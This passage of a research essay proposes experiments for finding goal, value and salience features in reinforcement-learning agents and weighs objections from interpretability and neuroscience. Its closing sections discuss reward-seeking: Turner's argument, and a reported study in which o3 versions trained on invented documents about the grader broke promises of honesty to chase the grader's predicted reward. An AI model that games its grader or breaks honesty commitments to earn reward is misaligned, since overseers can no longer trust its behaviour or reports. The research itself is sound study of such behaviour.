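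Their interventions worked less well. They copied in activity from prompts in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else, and the model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Replacing that much activity is much like giving the model a new map. The goal signal may therefore be spread across the network, or the model may have no goal signal apart from its record of the map.

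### A test with two objects

Suppose a red object and a blue object stand at opposite ends of the five-cell corridor, and an agent starts in the middle. An instruction names one object, and the agent gets a reward only for collecting it. A display shows whether the reward is 1 or 2. The researchers train the agent on every combination of object positions, instructions and reward sizes, then freeze its weights.

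The researchers can now change one thing at a time. As before, changing the size of the reward changes the middle cell's value but not the correct first step, while swapping the objects or changing the instruction reverses the step without changing the value. If the researchers do both, the agent should head for a different object in the same place, which distinguishes a feature for the object from a feature for the place. In a corridor, the agent reaches each place by moving in a particular direction, so the researchers should repeat the test in an open room, where it can approach the same place from opposite sides.

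They also need a way for value to affect behaviour. On some runs, pressing a button ends the run immediately and gives a reward of 1. An agent that has learned about the button should press it when the object's reward is 1, because the middle cell's value is then only 0.81 (with γ at 0.9), and ignore it when the object's reward is 2.

Testing for salience requires giving the agent another input, such as a battery gauge. During training, the red object is a charger, but the agent encounters it only on runs where the battery is already full. On other runs, with a green charger, the agent learns that a low battery reduces its reward. It also learns that it can't reach anything behind glass. In the test, the battery is low, the instruction names the blue object, and the red object is behind glass, so approaching it brings no reward. If the agent approaches the red object anyway on the first such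 run, but ignores it when the battery is full, then the low battery has increased the red object's pull without the agent having learned about that object while the battery was low.

Once the researchers have a candidate feature, they can run the agent twice, changing one thing between runs, then copy the feature's activity from the second run into the first and watch where the agent goes. As a control, they should copy activity between runs where that thing stays the same. The table shows what to expect if the feature carries value, one of two kinds of goal, or the salience of the red object.

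| Change | Value | Goal: which object | Goal: which place | Salience of the red object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructed object pays 2 instead of 1 | Rises | Same | Same | May rise if that object is red |
| The objects swap ends | Same | Same | Switches | Same |
| The instruction changes from red to blue | Same | Switches | Switches | Same |
| The battery is low and the red object is behind glass | Same | Same | Same | Rises |
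| The researchers edit the feature | The agent changes its mind about the button | The agent goes to the other object, wherever it is | The agent goes to the other end, whichever object is there | The agent visits the red object, then heads for the instructed one |

The detour in the last column would not by itself establish salience. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learns to reach a goal without external reward. Its critic describes each place with a list of numbers, and the agent favours actions that lead to places whose descriptions resemble the goal's. When the researchers gave a patch of one room the same description as the goal, the agent visited that room far more and often detoured through the patch, even on runs when it reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the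 opposite description, the agent avoided it.

This edit separated the agent's destination from what attracted it on the way. But Bastankhah and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that this agent treats resemblance to the goal as a reward, so the edit may only have made the patch valuable. The battery test is meant to rule out that explanation.

A feature that passes the test for "which object" could still represent the instruction rather than the agent's goal. The agent's mistakes can distinguish the two, as the rats' mistakes did in the ten-well maze. If the instruction names red and the agent goes to blue, a goal feature should indicate blue and a record of the instruction should indicate red. A fully trained agent may make too few mistakes for this test, so researchers could use a copy saved earlier in training.

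Hyeon and colleagues' four-by-four grid would be a convenient place to start because it already has a red cube and a blue cube, and a computer can calculate the exact values and best actions by searching every state.

### Which steps need retraining

If the agent has learned to use the instruction, the display and the gauge, researchers can make every change in the table without retraining it. An ordinary agent has no such inputs. If researchers change the reward only in the training program, an agent with frozen weights will behave as before, and they will have to retrain it to see any effect. The result would then reflect learning and couldn't show whether the agent can revalue an object immediately.

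Moving an object requires no retraining, but an agent that has always found it in one place may ignore it elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent did. An experimenter can't switch the target of an agent trained to collect only red objects, so the agent would need training with both instructions. Retraining can also change how the network represents things, so the researchers would have to find the feature again. For the battery test, the agent must not practise with the red object while its battery is low, because the test is supposed to rule out value learned through such practice.

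### The microprocessor objection

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers already understand. They used an exact simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console and treated three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as its behaviours. When they removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, but a careless researcher might conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it.

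The objection is strong against experiments that only damage a system. Zeroing Xu and colleagues' "value neurons" made a language model worse at mathematics, just as removing certain transistors makes a chip worse at running Donkey Kong. In the two-object test, the edited agent must go to the other object by a sensible route and follow that object when it moves. Damage to a general-purpose part is unlikely to produce this behavior.

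Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and the two-object test likewise changes one thing at a time. They also recommend trying methods on systems whose workings are known. Researchers could build an agent with a labelled goal input, as Banino and colleagues did, and check that the protocol finds it. Even then, the researchers might learn how to redirect an agent without learning how it works out a route, and Jonas and Kording would reasonably say that the researchers didn't yet understand the agent.

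### Different origins

We shouldn't expect an artificial agent to have "wanting" just because rats do. Evolution produced the rat's brain, while an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to improve a score. Jonas and Kording accept a version of this objection to their own work, since a small team of engineers designed the chip they studied. A rat can revalue salt immediately because its ancestors needed salt to survive, and nothing comparable has happened to a maze agent.

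The objection has less force against the tests, because a double dissociation in an agent is evidence about that agent, however it developed. Some differences between brains and artificial networks make the tests easier to interpret. For example, a network with frozen weights can't slowly relearn a lost ability, as an injured brain might.

### An agent without a goal inside it

More seriously, the agent may have no separate goal representation to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, so the goal may have no common internal sign. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They also point out that a goal is hard to specify.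 For example, a mouse that runs to cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything yellow.

The classifier's failure is weak evidence against the two-object test, because the test looks for a feature in one network's activity and doesn't depend on other networks having the same feature. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite El-Gaby and colleagues' mice as tracking their progress without having to represent a goal. But the activity of some neurons in those mice predicted a return to a particular place, so the recordings don't clearly support the argument.

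Experimenters can narrow down what an agent's goal is by adding more objects to the test, although no finite set of objects can exclude every alternative. For example, an agent that goes to a red ball might be after that ball or after anything red, and adding a red cube would help to tell which.

Amir and colleagues propose that an agent's goal determines how it divides up its experience, so its model of the world and its sense of what is valuable develop together. If so, a new instruction might change the agent's activity so much that no single feature switches from red to blue. Researchers would then have to look for value separately under each instruction, much as Elston and Wallis found separate directions for value in two task states. If all the edits fail, the agent may have no separable goal, or it may have one that is spread too widely for the edits to reach.

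### Reward as a teacher and as a target

In his influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent is after reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. He expects that training will usually not produce agents whose main aim is reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was responding to rubbish and bins when it was rewarded, so training strengthens those responses. It may later learn that the button causes reward and still have no reason to press it.

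Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in the maze, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making this their aim.

*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern as a critic who holds that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The criticism is most convincing for agents that plan, because a program that searches possible futures and picks the one with the most predicted reward is pursuing reward in a straightforward sense. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan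 with a model. The CoinRun agent was trained with this kind of algorithm, and its behaviour fits his argument well, since reward taught it to run right and it ran past the coin.

Recent evidence from language models is less favourable to Turner. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents about the grader, the process that scores a model's answers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. For a late version, the copy trained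 on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late version's behaviour comes close to Turner's definition, because it usually gave up finishing the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But keeping the promise could count as part of the task, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow the grader to protect some other aim. The o3 versions also learned from text first, a case Turner said he had not analysed, and were then trained on a broad range of tasks, which he acknowledged might strengthen thoughts about reward.

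The two-object test would therefore also need to check whether such a model pursues whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Researchers could train the model on documents in which the grader rewards collecting the blue object, then instruct it to collect the red one.
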